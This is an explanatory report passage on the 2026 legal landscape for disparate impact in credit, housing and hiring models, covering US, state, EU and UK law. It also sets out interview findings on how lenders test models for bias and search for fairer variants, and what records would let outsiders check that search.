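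The most serious legal objection is that using group data to choose a model is itself disparate treatment. In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious college admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. Black and colleagues answer that the universities used race to decide on individual applicants, while a developer comparing finished models makes no decision about any individual. The chosen model then applies the same rule to everyone. They add that the case rested on the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, which does not directly bind private companies.

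This reply works best when developers train variants without group data and use that data only to compare the variants. Black and colleagues concede that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns, and setting a separate threshold for each group is riskier, because two people with the same score can get different decisions. An applicant whom the old model would have approved might also argue that she lost her loan because the lender wanted a different racial result. The lender would have a strong response, that nobody classified her personally, but a pending Supreme Court case could affect how courts treat such motives.

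### US federal law in December 2026

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has removed disparate impact from Regulation B, its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The change, published on 22 April 2026, took effect on 21 July. The old official commentary allowed for liability unless a practice met a business need that less disparate means could not reasonably achieve as well. This test brought less discriminatory alternatives into credit law. The new text states that the Act does not provide for any such test.

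The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues that the Act lacks the language about effects that courts have relied on in other statutes, and that the old rule rested only on committee reports. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, disagrees. Its *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* points out that Congress modelled the Act on employment law that already covered disparate impact, and that regulators and courts had read the Act that way for 50 years. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the Act covers disparate impact. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, the Court's conservative majority may well side with the bureau.

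The rule changes a regulation and leaves the statute as it was. A rejected applicant can still sue under the Act, but has to persuade a court that the bureau has misread it. The position in other areas is as follows:

| Area | Disparate impact claims in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Credit in general | Rejected in Regulation B; the Act itself is unchanged and its meaning disputed |
| Mortgages and housing | Available under the Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court held in 2015; HUD proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on them |
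| Employment | Written into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act by Congress in 1991; the EEOC approved a rule in December 2026 rescinding its 1978 guidelines |
| State law | Varies; several states allow such claims for credit, housing or jobs |

The loss of the 1978 guidelines especially affects the choice among model variants, because the guidelines contained one of the clearest official statements that an employer should search for alternatives. An April 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability wherever they can, so employees and borrowers will have to rely more on private lawsuits and the states.

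Two lawsuits seek to overturn the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed the first in Washington in May 2026. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on 29 October, according to an NCLC press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund represent the plaintiffs in that case.

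The revised commentary could also restrict lenders who search for fairer variants. It still forbids neutral criteria that act as proxies for a protected characteristic if someone designed or applied them with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people on that basis. This prohibition might cover a lender that adds a feature solely to raise one group's approval rate. It applies less clearly to a lender that builds several variants for accuracy and picks the one with the smallest gap between groups, but no court has yet decided where the prohibition begins to apply.

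### The pending Supreme Court case

On 19 October 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026), a challenge to admissions at four selective middle schools in Maryland. Parents argue that the district adopted neutral criteria in order to admit fewer Asian American students. Balingit (2026) reports in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* that the lower court dismissed the case because those students were not underrepresented compared with their share of applicants. The question before the Court is whether people challenging a neutral admissions policy must show such underrepresentation.

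The case concerns intentional discrimination by a public body, so it does not directly test the disparate impact statutes. It could still affect the choice among variants. Suppose a group makes up 40% of applicants, and its share of places falls from 55% to 45% when a city replaces a model with a fairer variant. The lower court's approach would block the group's claim, because its share of places is still larger than its share of applicants. If the Supreme Court rejects that approach, the group could then argue that the city chose the variant to reduce the group's numbers.

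Somin (2026) supports that outcome in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*. He argues that the lower court's approach would let officials deliberately target a minority as long as it remained well represented. The district's written arguments are due on 19 January 2027. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the ruling could also affect employment law.

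### What the states still enforce

In September 2026, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states, including California, New York, Illinois and Washington, responded to the federal changes with the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. The guidance affirms that their civil rights laws cover unjustified disparate impacts, including cases where a less harmful option was available. It also argues that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws that Congress passed. The guidance creates no new obligations, so the details depend on each state's statutes and courts.

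NCLC adds that New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may break state law, and that Maryland amended its housing law in May 2026 to protect against discriminatory effects. A lender that uses one model nationwide therefore still has a legal reason to test it, even for car loans and credit cards, which the Fair Housing Act generally does not cover.

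### Laws that require testing directly

Disparate impact law mostly takes effect after the harm, when somebody sues. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to obtain an independent bias audit and publish a summary of it before using an automated hiring tool. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Local Law 144 sets no maximum gap and does not require employers to look for another variant, so a tool with a poor result can stay in use unless another law forbids it. An audit that pools many jobs can also miss disparities in particular positions, as happened with pymetrics.

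As passed, Colorado's 2024 AI law required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and required users to carry out impact assessments. The governor asked for revisions when he signed it, and legislators later moved its start date from February to June 2026. Because the law has been unsettled, companies should check the current statute before relying on the 2024 version.

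The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the most detailed provisions on test data. For high-risk systems, which include many used in credit, hiring and public benefits, Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and to take suitable measures against them. European law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health, but Article 10 allows developers to use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must limit access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards.

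Article 10 does not specify how large a gap is acceptable or which fairness measure to use. The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for those uses, to December 2027 at the latest, so the date in the 2024 text may no longer apply.

In Britain, the public sector equality duty requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The Court of Appeal applied it to software in *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), a challenge to the force's use of live facial recognition. The police had breached the duty because they had never taken reasonable steps to check the software for bias, either themselves or through independent testing, even though there was no clear evidence that it was biased. The manufacturer would not disclose details of its training data for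 commercial reasons, but the court held that this did not relieve the police of their duty.

A public body that buys a model therefore cannot simply accept the seller's assurance. But the duty concerns how an authority reaches its decision, so it does not dictate what to do about a bad result. Police chiefs later faced that question when they raised and then lowered the threshold for searches of the national database.

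### How US lenders test and search

Few industries have tested models for discrimination as long as American lending. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists from dozens of organisations. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the law described a dedicated fair lending team, which other industries often lack. The sample did not include small lenders or state regulators, and interviewees may have described their employers' practices too favourably.

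Lenders usually start by rating a model's risk. Models that approve loans or set prices get the closest scrutiny. Staff then review the model's features, sometimes sorting them into red (banned), yellow (needing more analysis) and green (clearly related to credit). For the riskiest models, they also compare outcomes between groups, with measures such as the adverse impact ratio. Outside mortgages, most lenders have no records of applicants' race, so they infer it from surnames and addresses using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The law covers more characteristics than race and sex, but one engineer said that lenders tested mainly for those two because regulators seemed satisfied with that.

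Some tests would miss a large disparity. One lender compared each group's predicted default rate with its historical rate, and considered the model low-risk if the two were similar. Suppose Black borrowers have historically defaulted 12% of the time, and the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 15%. A model that predicts a 12% risk for every Black applicant would refuse none of them, while a model that predicts 4% for half of them and 20% for the other half would refuse half. Both models would pass the test because their predictions average 12%.

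Most interviewees who described searching for a fairer model after finding a disparate impact said their main method was to drop one feature at a time and retrain. A few described developing thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest within a performance tolerance of 1–2%. Several considered dropping features one at a time outdated for complex models. One said they had never seen two institutions do the testing and the search in exactly the same way.

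Modellers often tolerated almost no loss of performance. Some rejected any alternative that scored below the original model's 0.50 on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, even one that scored 0.49. The statistic is the largest difference, at any threshold, between the share of defaulters and the share of other borrowers that the model flags. A score of 0.50 could mean flagging 70% of defaulters and 20% of the rest, and 0.49 could mean flagging 69% and 20%. A difference that small can be due to chance on a test set with 1,000 defaulters, so the modellers may have been rejecting fairer models for no good reason.

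One specialist pointed out that some lenders are inconsistent, because they let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% through ordinary ageing before they retrain it, but would not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. A lender may have reasons to treat the two losses differently, since delaying retraining saves money, but its maintenance policy is still good evidence of how much lost performance it can tolerate.

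### The wall between modellers and group data

Many lenders keep the people who build models away from demographic data, and a second team holds the data and runs the tests. This is meant to prevent disparate treatment, because modellers who never see an applicant's race cannot put it in a model. In some companies, modellers could not see the test results either. An engineer told Black and colleagues that modellers would learn only that they had to change the model, not what was wrong with it.

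Having separate teams build models and test them for bias may have worked when models were small and quick to rebuild. With larger models, it leads to long exchanges between the teams, and some people have left their jobs over it. A few lenders now let the modelling team do both, but the team tests for disparate impact only after choosing its best-performing model.

Another lender gave its modellers an automatic tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race, but limited how often they could use it. A lawyer there worried that someone could run it 150 times and infer the demographic information. For example, if removing a feature always reduces the estimated bias, the modeller learns that the feature is related to race.

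The limit also reduces overfitting from reusing test data, but a strict limit rules out a broad search. The better solution is to train all the candidates first, without group data, and then have the second team or a program measure them together. Some lenders already do something similar, using demographic data only to choose among trained models. One engineer said the legal and compliance staff had readily approved it.

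### Who decides, and why regulators matter

Business executives usually decide, with advice from the fair lending team. According to one engineer, an executive may conclude that a fairer model is not worth the cost and accept the legal risk of keeping the original. Executives also decide, generally case by case, how much performance to give up for fairness. Black and colleagues found that this led to frequent conflict, and that some staff resorted to asking colleagues whether they would want their grandmothers to know what the company was doing.

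Companies tested their models for bias mainly because regulators might examine their testing. Financial regulators can routinely inspect a lender's testing without waiting for a complaint. The EEOC relies almost entirely on complaints from people who believe an employer has discriminated against them, and applicants rarely know how a model treated everyone else. A lawyer at one lender said the company searched for alternative models more to avoid an unpleasant examination than out of fear of being sued. One insurance specialist saw no regular testing in that industry and thought companies would not start until somebody required it.

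Regulators who examined lenders gave little guidance on which tests to run or how much performance to give up to reduce bias. This allowed some lenders to try better methods and others to do the minimum. One lawyer's company often did not test ordinary credit models at all, because it was confident it could defend them as common practice. Some teams designed their search for alternative models mainly to satisfy examiners, which is easier than finding a model worth adopting.

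Much of this pressure has now gone at the federal level. The CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement, according to a summary by the law firm Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). If examinations were the main reason for searching, lenders will probably search less, except where state regulators take over or they expect federal policy to change back. The interviews came before these changes, so they cannot show whether lenders now search less.

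### A record that an outsider can judge

When a lender wants to launch a model with a disparate impact, its staff often write a memo justifying it to regulators. A specialist told Black and colleagues that the memo covers the model, its features, its performance, the tests, any viable alternatives and the reasons for adopting or rejecting them. Two lenders could truthfully report that they found no viable alternative after very different searches. One might drop each of 15 features in turn and accept no loss of performance. The other might compare 2,000 variants, accept a loss of up to one point and check the best on 10,000 new cases. The second search is far better evidence that no viable alternative exists, but a reader can tell the searches apart only if the memos describe them.

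A fuller record would contain these entries:

| Entry | What it lets an outsider check |
|---|---|
| The fairness measure, groups, largest acceptable gap and performance tolerance, with the date of each choice and later change | Whether the organisation chose them before seeing results |
| Every variant it trained, with its performance and gap | How broad the search was, and how far luck could have flattered the winner |
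| Why the search stopped | Whether more effort was likely to help |
| Which data it used for training, selection and the final test | Whether the reported gap comes from new cases |
| Counts of correct and wrong decisions in each group, and how it identified group members | How uncertain the gap is, and whether another measure gives a different answer |
| The places, periods and conditions it tested, and those it did not | Where the results may not apply |
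| The cost of each fairer variant it rejected, in money or additional mistakes | Whether the reason for rejecting it is convincing |
| Who made the decision, and any advice they overruled | Who is responsible |
| The exact model, threshold and numerical settings | Whether the model in use is the one it tested |

The counts are especially valuable, because a reader can use them to calculate measures that the organisation preferred not to report.

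Companies have a reason to keep less detailed records. A fairer variant that a lender found and rejected could become evidence against it in court, and one lawyer in the interview study warned that testing that the law doesn't require could add to a company's risk. The proposed duty to search for fairer variants would partly reverse this incentive. Black and colleagues argue that, under this duty, regulators and courts should assume a company has failed to search if it cannot show how it did so.

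Examinations are also confidential, so the people the model affects may never see even a good record. An organisation can publish the summary and group totals and give the full record to a regulator or independent auditor. It can also run outsiders' tests itself and give them only the totals, as Amsterdam did for reporters.
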